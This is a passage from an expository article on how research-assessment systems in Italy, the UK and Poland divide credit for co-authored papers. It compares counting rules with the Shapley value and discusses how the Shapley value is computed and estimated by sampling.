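| K's three best and two of L's | 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 and 2.1 |

The Shapley value now depends on which selection is used. The proof that the selection doesn't matter assumed that each person's limit stays the same when others leave. Here, L has only one paper in the first selection because K uses four of the five places. If K left, L would have two places and would need a second paper, but the university did not submit one and ANVUR never scored one.

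Marginality also fails, whichever papers the department submits. If we count all the papers that K and L have written, K can reach 2 alone and L 1.6, so the total would fall by 3 without K and by 2.6 without L. These losses add up to 5.6, but the department has only 4.6 to divide, so no balanced rule can give both researchers what the department would lose without them. Unlike in an allocation game, K and L are worth more together than apart, because each brings places that the other can use.

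Department scores avoid this problem because the number of places in one department doesn't depend on other departments. The 2020–2024 rules therefore make department scores less arbitrary and individual scores harder to justify.

### What ANVUR has published

ANVUR published the first results of the 2020–2024 round on 16 April 2026, according to the University of Insubria's *VQR 2020–2024* (2026). The final report, ANVUR's *Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca 2020-2024* (2026), followed on 28 May. It covers 132 institutions, 75,869 researchers and almost 200,000 publications. Its department indicators express each department's result as a fraction of the total for its scientific area.

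ANVUR warns that a full comparison with earlier rounds is not always possible because the criteria and methods, including how papers are counted, have changed. The report's totals include a paper each time someone submits it, and a separate figure for "unique" products leaves out the duplicates.

In a June 2026 presentation of the results, the University of Camerino said the ministry would use funding indicators that combine the quality of an institution's work with its size relative to other institutions (Unicam, 2026). The ministry had not yet decided how much weight each indicator would have in the 2026 funding.

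### Why the rules have lasted

Credit by assignment is easy to apply because a university already has a list of who submitted which paper, and the score is a sum that anyone with the list can check. At a university as large as Sapienza, even estimating the Shapley value takes hours of computing. A university that used it would also have to explain why B gets credit for P3, a paper that A wrote alone.

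ANVUR's way of releasing scores also makes the problems hard to see. Lupia and colleagues report that in the 2011–2014 round, ANVUR disclosed each paper's score only to its authors. It published results for recent hires by department and discipline, and results for PhD committees by committee. A researcher who gave up a joint paper therefore could not find out how much this had lowered their department's score, and outsiders could not recalculate the scores under another rule. Publishing only totals protects individuals, and some errors cancel out within each group, but outsiders cannot tell how large the remaining errors are.

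A third reason is that ANVUR designed the exercise to compare institutions. The assignment of papers to authors is harmless for that purpose and matters only when someone uses the scores to judge the authors or their departments. Greco and Scarcello argue that this reuse was predictable, because the assessment was so expensive that the ministry and the universities would want to get more out of it. They add that people often criticise using VQR scores to judge individuals but seldom notice that the same objection applies to departments.

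ANVUR states in its 2026 report that the VQR does not evaluate individual researchers, and that its results cannot be used in any way to decide on their careers or participation in research. It also advises against comparing scientific areas, because each area applied its own criteria, and against comparing disciplines within an institution, because researchers could supply from one to four papers. Greco and Scarcello note that ANVUR's report on the first round had already called it incorrect to use the results for individuals.

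The assignment still affects some results despite the warning. The 2020–2024 round has separate quality profiles for permanent staff and for recruitment, and the recruitment profile covers 42,770 researchers hired or promoted during the period, more than half of the total. A department can submit a joint paper only once, so if one of its authors was recently promoted and another was not, the department's choice of author determines which profile gets the credit.

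## Do the usual ways of counting co-authored work satisfy these properties?

Most counts of research output involve no cap and no selection. People compiling a ranking or serving on a promotion committee take a list of publications and decide how much credit each author gets for each joint paper. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) lists 32 rules for this, introduced between 1981 and 2018. The Leiden Ranking of universities lets users switch between two of the rules, and the order of the universities changes when they do.

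### Full, fractional and order-weighted counting

Full counting gives every author full credit for the paper, while equal fractional counting gives each of $m$ authors $1/m$ of the credit. Twenty of Gauffriau's 32 rules divide one credit unequally, based on the order of the authors' names.

Harmonic counting, a common rule of this kind, gives the author in position $i$ a share proportional to $1/i$. Hagen (2014), in *Publication metrics*, bases it on three principles: the authors share one credit, earlier authors generally get more than later ones, and each author gets less as the list grows. The A-index, which *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) uses to study early-career researchers, requires only that the shares add up to 1 and fall with position. Each author's share is the average over all divisions that meet these conditions, treated as equally likely.

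For a paper with six authors, the rules give these shares:

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Equal fractional counting | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Harmonic counting | 0.408 | 0.204 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 1 |
| A-index | 0.408 | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.103 | 0.061 | 0.028 | 1 |

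Full counting treats equal contributors equally but fails budget balance, since a paper with six authors produces six credits. This matters when the counts are used to divide money or a joint score, but not when they are meant to show how many papers someone took part in, because then there is no total to divide. Gauffriau also reports the argument for full counting that researchers count their own publications this way.

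*Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) treats full and equal fractional counting as the two ends of a continuum. One way to move between them is to give each of a paper's $m$ authors $(1/m)^a$ credit, where $a = 0$ is full counting and $a = 1$ is equal fractional counting. For co-authored papers, only $a = 1$ satisfies budget balance. With $a = 1/2$, four authors each get half a paper, for a total of two papers.

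Order-weighted rules are budget balanced, but whether they treat equals equally depends on the worths, as in the earlier case of a lead author with two minor co-authors. Unequal shares violate equal treatment if the worths depend only on who is an author, but the same shares can be Shapley values if the worths also depend on the order of names.

Harmonic counting gives three authors shares of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Suppose that 3/11 of the paper's value comes from work that only the first author could supply, 2/11 from work that either of the first two could supply, and 6/11 from work that any of the three could supply. Dividing each part equally among those who could supply it gives the first author $3/11 + 1/11 + 2/11 = 6/11$, the second $1/11 + 2/11 = 3/11$ and the third 2/11. Making the three parts equal gives the A-index instead. Any shares that decrease down the author list and add up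 to 1 can be produced this way, so equal treatment does not determine which order-weighted rule is right, and the sizes of the parts need a separate justification.

It is difficult to judge whether harmonic counting is fair because the order of names means different things in different fields. Where authors sign alphabetically, it gives more credit to those whose surnames come earlier in the alphabet. Where the senior researcher signs last, it gives that person the smallest share. *The α-Index* (2026) includes a baseline that follows the second convention, giving 0.67 to the first of six authors, 0.23 to the last and 0.025 to each of the others. These shares also sum to one, but they are just as much a matter of convention.

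### When equal fractional counting is the Shapley value

Without a cap, a coalition can claim every paper with at least one author in it. As the argument with one-paper games showed, the Shapley value then divides each paper equally among its authors, each of whom is equally likely to be the first to join. If paper $p$ is worth $w_p$ and has $m_p$ authors, author $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{p \text{ written by } i} \frac{w_p}{m_p},$$

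which is equal fractional counting. Karpov (2014), in *Equal weights coauthorship sharing and the Shapley value are equivalent*, used this equivalence to justify fractional counting. It also makes the Shapley value very easy to calculate, since nobody has to list any coalitions.

*Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu, 2019) describes two of Karpov's games. In the full credit game, a coalition gets a paper if it includes any of the authors, as above. In the full obligation game, it gets the paper only if it includes all of them. The games are duals of each other, so their Shapley values are the same. But if one of two co-authors drops out, the other's share of their joint paper rises from 1/2 to 1 in the full credit game and falls from 1/2 to 0 in the full obligation game. Fractional counting therefore doesn't show whether a researcher's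 record depends on a famous collaborator. Istrate and colleagues report, with regret, that Romania has used slightly modified versions of this measure in its minimum standards for academic posts.

The calculation requires knowing who wrote what with whom. Suppose a group has four papers of equal value. One researcher is an author of all four, and two others are authors of two each. Their full counts are 4, 2 and 2, but their fractional counts depend on the overlap:

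| | First researcher | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other two worked on the same two papers | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| They worked on different papers | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Scaling the full counts to add up to 4 always gives 2, 1 and 1, which is right only in the second case. *Allocation under unknown overlaps* (Abraham and Avraham-Re'em, 2026) studies this problem for museum passes, film editing and other shared revenue. Its rule reconstructs the overlaps by assuming as little as possible about them, and here it gives 2.33, 0.83 and 0.83. This is a sensible estimate, but a university with its own publication records doesn't need to estimate the overlaps.

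### What a cap changes

A cap breaks the equivalence because the value of a paper to a group then depends on what else its members could submit. In the earlier case of A and B, who may submit three papers each, the joint paper P4 is worth 1. Without it, A could still submit three papers worth 2.8 in total, so P4 raises the worth of A alone by only 0.2. B's third-best paper is worth nothing, so P4 raises the worth of B alone by 1. Equal fractional counting gives each of them half a point for P4 despite this difference.

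| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractional counting of all seven papers | 3.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Shapley value | 2.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Worth alone | 3 | 2.6 | |
| Loss to the total without this person | 2.8 | 2.4 | |

Fractional counting violates marginality because it gives A more than A could achieve alone and gives B less than the university would lose without B. It does not account for B's spare place, without which one of A's papers would go unsubmitted.

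The equivalence still holds if nobody has written more papers of value than they have places, because every coalition can then submit everything its members wrote, as if there were no cap. It can also hold by symmetry when the cap binds. For example, two co-authors with one place each and two joint papers, worth 1 and 0.4, get 0.7 each under both rules.

In the case of A and B, fractional counting balances only because the one paper left out is worth nothing. In the case of the three researchers and eight papers, the papers are worth 58 in total and the university can score only 45. Counting only the submitted papers restores the balance but makes the shares depend on the selection:

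| Rule | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional counting, p3 submitted | 13.33 | 13.33 | 18.33 |
| Fractional counting, p5 submitted | 10.33 | 16.33 | 18.33 |
| Shapley value | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 |

Researchers r1 and r2 are equal in this game, so the second row also violates equal treatment. In both selections, r3 gets more than the 18 that r3 could get alone.

### People or departments as the players

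The level at which we divide credit also matters. Suppose a paper worth 1 has one author in department 1 and two in department 2. We can credit the authors and add up the shares in each department, or credit the departments directly.

| Method | Department 1 | Department 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for each author | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Full credit for each department | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal shares for the authors | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
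| Equal shares for the departments | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two rows are Shapley values of different games. The players are three interchangeable authors in one game and two interchangeable departments in the other, since either department could submit the paper without the other. Both divisions balance and treat their own players equally. Marginality doesn't help us choose between them, because removing either department alone would leave the total unchanged.

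If the two departments get 1/2 each and divide their shares equally among their authors, the author in department 1 gets 1/2 and the two in department 2 get 1/4 each. The co-authors therefore get unequal credit because the departments are treated equally. Game theorists call the result of this two-stage division the Owen value.

Gauffriau points out that credit by department or country also depends on where the boundaries lie. If a paper has addresses in ten countries, including England, Scotland and Wales, each country gets 1/10. If the United Kingdom counts as one country, eight remain and each gets 1/8, so the other seven gain although their work hasn't changed. Authors' shares don't depend on these boundaries, and a department's share is the sum of its members' shares. That is a good reason to divide credit among authors first when an institution will publish scores for both people and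 departments. The Danish Bibliometric Research Indicator does this, apart from a bonus for collaboration.

Dividing credit equally among departments makes more sense if only departments receive credit and the credit is for taking part. But a department that supplied one of ten authors then gets as much as the department that supplied the other nine.

### Splitting Sapienza

Institutional boundaries had a large effect on the 2011–2014 VQR. A university could submit a joint paper only once, but if the co-authors worked at different universities, each university could submit it. Demetrescu, Ribichini and Schaerf (2020), in *Are Italian research assessment exercises size-biased?*, tested whether this put large universities at a disadvantage. They divided Sapienza into imaginary smaller universities, calculated the best total for each, and compared the sum with the best total for Sapienza as a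 whole.

The simulations covered 2,816 researchers in fields that ANVUR assessed mainly with bibliometric data. Demetrescu and colleagues split the researchers into parts at random and averaged the results over ten trials. They also used a search algorithm that kept moving people between the parts as long as the total rose.

| Number of parts | Gain from a random split | Gain from the best split found |
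|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.26% | 11.03% |
| 4 | 10.05% | 12.30% |

The highest possible gain is about 12.31 per cent, if every researcher were a separate university. The total score would then be the sum of what each researcher could reach alone, so the best-papers rule would also exceed Sapienza's total by about 12.31 per cent.

The whole gain comes from submitting the same paper more than once. If each paper could count only once, the parts' submissions would together form a valid submission for the undivided university, so their total could not exceed its best total. Random splits capture most of the possible gain because they separate many co-authors. Two co-authors land in different halves about half the time, and a three-person paper has authors in both halves about three quarters of the time.

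The gain is smaller than the value of the duplicated papers because each duplicate replaces another paper. For example, counting P4 for both A and B raises their total by only 0.2, or 3.7 per cent, because it replaces a paper worth 0.8.

This also explains why the gain varied so much between fields. With the best split into four, it was 21.2 per cent in civil engineering but only 5.3 per cent in physics, although physics papers had more Sapienza authors on average. The physicists' average mark was 85.5 out of 100, so a physicist who gave up a joint paper usually had another good one to submit. Across nine fields, the gain had almost no correlation with the number of internal co-authors (−0.1) and a clearer negative correlation with the average mark (−0.54). Nine fields are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but we would expect this pattern from the allocation game.

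Demetrescu and colleagues put the cost to Sapienza at more than 25 million euros over 2016–2018, about a tenth of its VQR funding. This is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because the calculation splits only Sapienza. Splitting the other universities too would raise their scores, and they all compete for the same money. The scores are also estimates, with papers that went to peer review valued at 0. Demetrescu and colleagues think this makes the gain look smaller than it was, but a duplicate that replaces a paper wrongly valued at 0 also looks more profitable than it is, so the error could go either way.

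An assessment can remove this bias in two ways. The first is to let a paper count once for every co-author within a university, as the 2020–2024 VQR does to a limited extent. The undivided university then already scores the sum of what its researchers could score alone, so splitting adds nothing. The second is to make universities share one credit for each joint paper, so that splitting cannot make a paper count more than once.

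### The UK's Research Excellence Framework

The UK assesses its universities through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The overview of REF 2029 (2025), finalised in November 2026, sets a submission deadline of 24 November 2028 and says the results will guide about £2 billion of funding a year. Research outputs make up 55 per cent of the assessment. Each university submits its work in up to 34 disciplinary units and chooses which outputs to include.

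The output rules of REF 2029 (2025), as updated in January 2026, set the number of outputs at 2.5 times a unit's staff volume, which is roughly its number of full-time researchers. A co-authored output counts as one whole output, however many authors it has. Every university with an eligible author may submit it, and may do so in several units if it fits their subjects, but only once in each unit.

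The REF therefore uses full counting between units and counts a paper once within them, as the VQR did for universities. A unit whose members write together has fewer distinct papers to choose from than two units whose members write across the two units. We should expect a size effect like the one at Sapienza, though it may be smaller because places are pooled and a unit can fill them with its most productive members' work.

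Previous REF rounds set a minimum and a maximum number of outputs per person. According to Times Higher Education's *REF 2029*, the Royal Historical Society warned that removing the maximum could concentrate research among a few "star performers". The current rules have no minimum, and a unit is expected to explain any case where more than five outputs rely on the same person's employment.

REF 2029 also lets people bring papers without bringing places, because an output can qualify even if its author doesn't count towards the staff volume, for example because they have left. Suppose a unit has one full-time researcher, R, who brings 2.5 places, rounded up to 3, and one paper worth 1. A former colleague, Q, brings no places but has two eligible papers worth 1 each. R can score 1 alone, Q can score 0 alone, and together they can score 3.

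| | R | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractional counting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss to the total without this person | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The unit submits all three papers, and each has a single author, but the two rules give opposite results. The Shapley value credits R for the places that Q's papers fill. As with K and L in Italy's latest round, no balanced rule can satisfy marginality, because the losses add up to more than the total. REF 2029 says it is moving away from assessing individuals, and a university that used the results to score its staff would have to decide how to divide the credit between places and papers.

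### Poland's slots

Poland evaluates each discipline at each university separately. The current round covers 2022–2025. According to Gdańsk University of Technology's *Evaluation of the quality of scientific activities in 2026*, each discipline receives a category from A+ down to C, which affects its right to award degrees and the university's state subsidy.

The counting rules are in the Polish Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *Rozporządzenie Ministra Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego w sprawie ewaluacji jakości działalności naukowej* (2019), a regulation the ministry amended in July 2025. Articles in journals on the ministry's list are worth 20 to 200 points, depending on the journal. If $k$ of an article's $m$ authors report it for a discipline at one university, that discipline gets:

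- all the points if the article is worth 100 or more;
- a fraction $\sqrt{k/m}$ of the points if it is worth 40 or 70;
- a fraction $k/m$ if it is worth 20.

The last two fractions cannot fall below a tenth. Suppose an article has four authors, two at one university and one at each of two others:

| Value of the article | University 1 (two authors) | University 2 | University 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
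| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| 70 | 49.5 | 35 | 35 | 119.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Poland thus combines full counting, a rule between full and fractional counting, and equal fractional counting. The universities' points add up to the article's value only for the least valuable articles. Within a university, the $k$ authors divide its points equally. For the 200-point article, the two authors at University 1 get 100 points each and the other two get 200 each, so co-authors' credit depends on where they work.

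The University of Wrocław's *Ewaluacja 2022 2025* (2025) defines a "slot" as an author's unit share in a publication. If a university receives $P$ points for an article with a full value of $P_c$, each of the university's $k$ authors gets $P/k$ points and uses $P/(P_c k)$ slots. The article therefore earns $P_c$ points per slot, whatever the number of authors. A full-time researcher can fill up to four slots, and a discipline can count three for each full-time researcher. Apart from these limits, the best choice is to count the articles from the highest-valued journals first.

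A discipline can still gain from being split between universities. Two co-authors of a 200-point article who work in the same discipline at one university use one slot between them and earn 200 points. At separate universities they use two slots and earn 400 points, so the article fills a slot that would otherwise go to weaker work. With a 20-point article, the total points and slots are the same either way, so the discipline gains nothing from the split.

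Because a discipline has fewer slots than its members can fill, the choice between equally good articles can be arbitrary. Suppose two researchers have each written four articles alone, all worth 100 points, and their discipline has six slots. The discipline scores 600 whether it counts three articles from each or four from one and two from the other. The researchers' credit for the counted articles is 300 each in the first case, and 400 and 200 in the second.

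This resembles the pooled places in Italy's latest round, where the Shapley value also depended on the selection because ANVUR had not scored the unsubmitted papers. In Poland, an article has an official value whether or not it is counted, because the value comes from the journal list. A university can therefore calculate the worths from all eight articles, and each researcher's Shapley value is 300 under either selection. The drawback is that the points measure the journal and not the article.

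## What happens to the properties when the Shapley value is only estimated?

The examples so far are small enough for us to calculate every coalition's worth. Nobody can do this for a whole university, so we would have to estimate some of its researchers' scores. The axioms describe exact Shapley values, and estimates keep only some of the properties.

### Why exact calculation is out of reach

A group of $n$ contributors has $2^n$ coalitions, each needing its own best assignment, so we can't check them all when the group is large. When no cap binds, we don't need to, because the Shapley value equals fractional counting. For allocation games in general, Greco and Scarcello show that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete, so a fast method is very unlikely to exist.

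The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. One example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true by setting its variables to true or false. A problem in this class is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Such a method would also prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

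The proof starts from another counting problem. There are $n$ dots on the left and $n$ on the right, with lines joining some of the left dots to right dots. A perfect matching is a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once. Finding one is easy, but counting them all is #P-complete.

This becomes an allocation game if each line is a contributor with two places and each dot is a good worth 2. Each line can claim the dots at its two ends, and any line can claim a single extra good worth 1. Another contributor, α, has one place and can claim only the extra good. If the lines in a coalition share no dots, each fills both places with its own dots, and α adds 1 by taking the extra good. If two lines share a dot, one of them has a spare place for the extra good, and α adds nothing. α's Shapley value is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers of sets of each size in which no lines share a dot.

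Greco and Scarcello recover the number of perfect matchings from a single Shapley value by using nine copies of each line and reading off the terms like the digits of a number. This would work if the terms were whole numbers, but they are fractions. The theorem still holds, because we can use several games instead. Adding rivals who can also claim only the extra good changes the weights in the sum, so the games with 0 to $n$ rivals give $n + 1$ independent equations for the $n + 1$ unknown counts.

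The goods in these games have only two values, so coarse grades like ANVUR's don't make the problem easier.

### Simplifying the game without changing any shares

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and most researchers share papers with only a few colleagues. Lupia and colleagues use four steps that make the game smaller and leave every Shapley value the same:

1. **Drop papers worth 0.** They never change a coalition's worth, but they can link people who have no other paper in common.
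2. **Separate unconnected groups.** If no paper links two groups, the full game is the sum of their separate games. By additivity and the null-player axiom, we can solve each game on its own.
3. **Settle people who get their best papers in any case.** For some researchers, the total would fall without them by exactly what they could score alone. Their Shapley value is their solo score, and we can remove them from the game.
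4. **Shorten the lists.** With two places each, a researcher never submits a paper if that paper and their best other one are together worth less than the total would lose without the researcher. If the loss is 1.7 and the best other paper is worth 1, a paper worth 0.4 can come off that researcher's list.

Step 3 also works for any group $Z$ with $v(Z) + v(N \setminus Z) = v(N)$. Take some members $A$ of $Z$ and some outsiders $B$. Because the game is submodular, the remaining outsiders add no more to $Z$ and $B$ together than to $B$ alone. Therefore

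$$v(Z \cup B) \ge v(N) - v(N \setminus Z) + v(B) = v(Z) + v(B).$$

So $B$ adds at least $v(B)$ to all of $Z$, and therefore at least $v(B)$ to the smaller group $A$. $B$ can't add more than $v(B)$ to any group, so $v(A \cup B) = v(A) + v(B)$, and the game splits into two separate games.

The theorem about selected goods implies that the outsiders can reach all their best totals without the papers that $Z$ submits. We can therefore remove those papers from the outsiders' lists, which often splits the remaining network into smaller pieces.

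In the Sapienza data for 2011–2014, the first three steps left 1,135 of the 3,562 researchers, split into 156 groups, only two of which had more than ten members. Shortening the lists left 159 groups, the largest with 685 people and the next largest with 15. Exact calculation took milliseconds for groups of fewer than ten, and a group of 15 has only 32,768 coalitions. Only the group of 685, about a fifth of all 3,562 researchers, was too large to solve exactly.

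Exact methods also exist for networks that are nearly trees, at least when each person may receive one good. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, which has a treewidth of 1. Lupia and colleagues estimate that the large Sapienza group has a treewidth of 64, which is far too high for these methods.

### Limits from a person's co-authors

Each person's Shapley value lies between how much the total would fall without them and what they could score alone. Lupia and colleagues narrow this range by looking at the person's neighbours, the people who can claim at least one of the same goods.

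Suppose $i$ has $d$ neighbours, and let $R$ be everyone else. In a random order, the probability that exactly the neighbours in the set $P$ join before $i$ is

$$w_P = \frac{|P|!\,(d-|P|)!}{(d+1)!}.$$

Some members of $R$ may also have joined before $i$. They share no papers with $i$, but they can affect $i$'s contribution by competing with $i$'s neighbours for other papers. By submodularity, $i$ adds the most when nobody from $R$ has joined and the least when everyone in $R$ has. This gives

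$$\sum_P w_P\bigl(v(P \cup R \cup \{i\}) - v(P \cup R)\bigr) \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_P w_P\bigl(v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\bigr).$$

Suppose U and V wrote a paper worth 1, V and W wrote another worth 1, and each person may submit one paper. U could score 1 alone, but the total would be the same without U, so the simple limits on U's Shapley value are 0 and 1. Looking at when V, U's only neighbour, joins gives narrower limits. In half of the orders V joins after U, and U always adds 1. In the other half V joins before U, and U adds 1 if W is absent and nothing if W is present. The limits are therefore 1/2 and 1, and U's Shapley value is 2/3. Both of the others are V's neighbours, so V's limits both equal the exact value, also 2/3.

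For a researcher with $d$ neighbours, this calculation involves $2^d$ sets of neighbours instead of $2^n$ coalitions. Of the 685 researchers, 681 had at most 19 neighbours, which means at most 524,288 sets each. For the other four, Lupia and colleagues used the simple lower limit. In a test group of 26 people, the two limits were equal for everyone.

### Sampling random orders

A person's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all orders of joining, so we can estimate it by averaging over $m$ random orders. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues analyse this method in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*.

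If everyone's estimate uses the same orders, the estimates balance exactly, because the contributions along any one order add up to $v(N)$. For the three researchers and eight papers, the order r1, r2, r3 gives 17, 13 and 15, which add up to 45.

Marginality also holds exactly, because it holds along every single order and therefore for an average over any sample of them.

Estimated shares need not satisfy equal treatment. Researchers r1 and r2 are equal, but that order gives one 17 and the other 13. Sampling more orders shrinks the typical gap but does not guarantee that it closes. For example, when three co-authors share a single paper worth 1, whoever joins first adds 1 and the others add nothing. With 1,000 shared orders, the gap between two co-authors' estimated shares has a standard deviation of 0.026, about 8 per cent of the correct share of 1/3. Drawing a separate sample of 1,000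 orders for each person reduces this to 0.021, because a high count for one no longer means a low count for the others. However, the three shares then need not add up to 1.

### Medians and scaling

To make a large error less likely, Liben-Nowell and colleagues repeat the whole procedure several times and take each person's median estimate. Medians need not balance. Suppose that three runs of ten orders give the three co-authors these estimates:

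| | First co-author | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Run 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Scaling the medians restores the balance and here gives everyone the correct 1/3. But scaling unconnected groups together can shift credit from one group to another. Suppose a fourth researcher has written a separate paper alone, also worth 1. The estimates are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1, which sum to 1.9, while the two papers are worth 2. Scaling raises the fourth researcher's score to 1.05 and gives the three co-authors only 0.95 between them, which violates marginality. A university can avoid this by scaling each unconnected group to its own total.

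Scaling also weakens the guarantee on each estimate. If every estimate is within 5 per cent of the correct value, the sum can also be 5 per cent too low. Scaling then raises every estimate, and the error in one that was already 5 per cent too high can reach 10.5 per cent. For the error to stay within 5 per cent after scaling, each estimate must be within about 2.4 per cent beforehand, which takes roughly four times as many samples.

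The methods compare as follows:

| Property | Average over shared orders | Medians, then scaling | Separate samples for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | holds | holds | fails unless scaled |
| Equal treatment | approximate | approximate | approximate |
| Null contributors get 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| Marginality | holds | can fail | can fail |
| Selection independence | holds for given random draws | holds for given random draws | holds for given random draws |

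Selection independence still holds, because every optimal selection gives the same worths and so the same estimates from the same random draws. But the draws are arbitrary, and a second run with new draws would change the scores. A university could publish the starting number of its random generator in advance, so that nobody could rerun the program until they liked the result.

### How many samples are enough

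Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove their accuracy guarantee for supermodular games, in which people add more to larger coalitions. The preprint by Lupia and colleagues describes allocation games as supermodular. The games are actually submodular, and the journal version corrects this. The guarantee still applies because the dual game is supermodular and has the same Shapley values.

The argument also works directly for allocation games. Let $X$ be the amount person $i$ adds when people join in a random order, so that the average of $X$ is $\phi_i$. Person $i$ adds the most when joining first, which happens in one order out of $n$. Because $X$ is never negative, this largest amount is at most $n\phi_i$, since otherwise it alone would push the average above $\phi_i$. The average of $X^2$ is therefore at most $n\phi_i \cdot \phi_i$, and the variance of $X$ is at most $(n-1)\phi_i^2$.

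Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance into a limit on the chance of a large error. With $m$ orders, the probability that $i$'s estimate is wrong by a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$\frac{n-1}{m\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Adding the failure probabilities over $n$ people shows that $4n(n-1)/\varepsilon^2$ sampled orders are enough to give everyone an accurate estimate with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the sampling and taking the median of each person's estimates raises that probability.

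Liben-Nowell and colleagues later noted that one step in their original proof was wrong, and referred readers to a doctoral thesis, Maleki (2015), *Addressing the computational issues of the Shapley value*, for a corrected proof of a version of the theorem. They also show that the guarantee holds only if the game is supermodular and nobody lowers a coalition's worth by joining it. If either condition is missing, no fast method that looks up the worths of coalitions can reliably tell whether someone's Shapley value is zero.

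This number of orders covers the worst case, in which one person's contributions vary enormously. In an allocation game, we know how much they can vary. The range $r_i$ is person $i$'s solo score minus what the total would lose without $i$. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to quantities with a known range. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta_i$, it is enough to take

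$$m_i = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2/\delta_i)\; r_i^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

samples. Here $\varepsilon$ is an amount, not a percentage, and the group's size matters only through $\delta_i$. For 685 people and an overall failure probability of 1 per cent, $\delta_i$ is 0.01/685. Suppose a researcher adds between 0.5 and 1.5 to every coalition and has a Shapley value of at least 1. An error below 0.05 is then at most 5 per cent and requires 2,366 samples. For the same group and accuracy, the method of Liben-Nowell and colleagues needs about 18.7 billion orders.

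Maleki and colleagues point out that everyone can share the same sampled orders if there are enough for the person who needs the most samples. Their basic algorithm does this, so its estimates add up to the total without scaling. They also propose sampling coalitions of each size separately, with more samples for larger coalitions, where contributions may vary more. That version draws different samples for each person, so it loses budget balance.

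### The Sapienza run

Lupia and colleagues ran the method based on Maleki and colleagues' formula on the group of 685, using 24 parallel threads on one server. They aimed for estimates within 5 per cent of the correct values with 99 per cent probability. They only estimated how long the method of Liben-Nowell and colleagues would have taken on this group with the same settings.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
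| Sampling as in Liben-Nowell and colleagues | about 3.33 years (estimated) |
| Sampling as in Maleki and colleagues | 11.75 hours |
| Finding the range of each person's contributions | under 3 minutes |
| Calculating the lower limits from neighbours | about 160 hours |

The 11.75 hours exclude the time spent calculating limits from neighbours, which brought the total to about a week. A percentage guarantee needs a lower limit on each person's Shapley value, because the allowed error is a percentage of that unknown value. The simple lower limit is often 0, as it is for U, and then it gives no usable sample size.

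In small tests, both methods were more accurate than guaranteed. For groups of 15, 23 and 26 people, with an allowed error of 30 per cent, the slower method's largest error was about 1 per cent and the faster method's was just under 10 per cent.

Lupia and colleagues sampled each person separately with the faster method, and they describe no scaling afterwards, so the 685 estimates would not add up exactly to the group's total. They would have added up if everyone's estimates had come from the same random orders. Shared orders also need only one new assignment per contribution instead of two, because the worth of the people already there is known from the previous step. But they require as many samples for everyone as for the person who needs the most.

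It is also unclear whether the faster method estimated the Shapley value. Lupia and colleagues say that the program drew "uniformly distributed random subsets" of a person's colleagues. If every subset was equally likely, the program estimated the Banzhaf value, which gives each of three co-authors 1/4 of their paper instead of 1/3. To estimate the Shapley value, it would have to draw the people who come before $i$ in a random order, or first draw a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. The two values are equal when no paper has more than two authors and no cap binds, but otherwise they can differ. For U, V and W, where the cap binds, U's Banzhaf value is 3/4 and U's Shapley value is 2/3. The errors in the tests are too large to show which value the program estimated.

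Even if the sampling was done correctly, an error of 5 per cent is large compared with some of the differences between division rules. Researcher A's Shapley value is 2.9, and A's score under credit by assignment is 2.8. An estimate within 5 per cent could be as low as 2.76, which is further from the correct value than the 2.8 it was meant to replace. Reducing the error to 1 per cent takes 25 times as many samples, or about 12 days for the sampling alone.

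### Guarantees of approximate equal treatment

If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the correct value, the estimates for two equal contributors differ by at most $2\eta$. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025), a paper on measuring how much training data contribute to a machine-learning model, states this for groups of data. At Sapienza, two equal researchers whose correct score is 2 could receive 1.9 and 2.1 if the error is 5 per cent.

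Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, also study the value of training data. The contributors are training examples, and a coalition's worth is, for instance, the accuracy of a model trained on them. They show experimentally that sampling can give two identical examples different values, which matters to anyone who sells data at those prices. They then replace the exact axioms with three approximate ones:

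- A null contributor's estimate must be close to 0.
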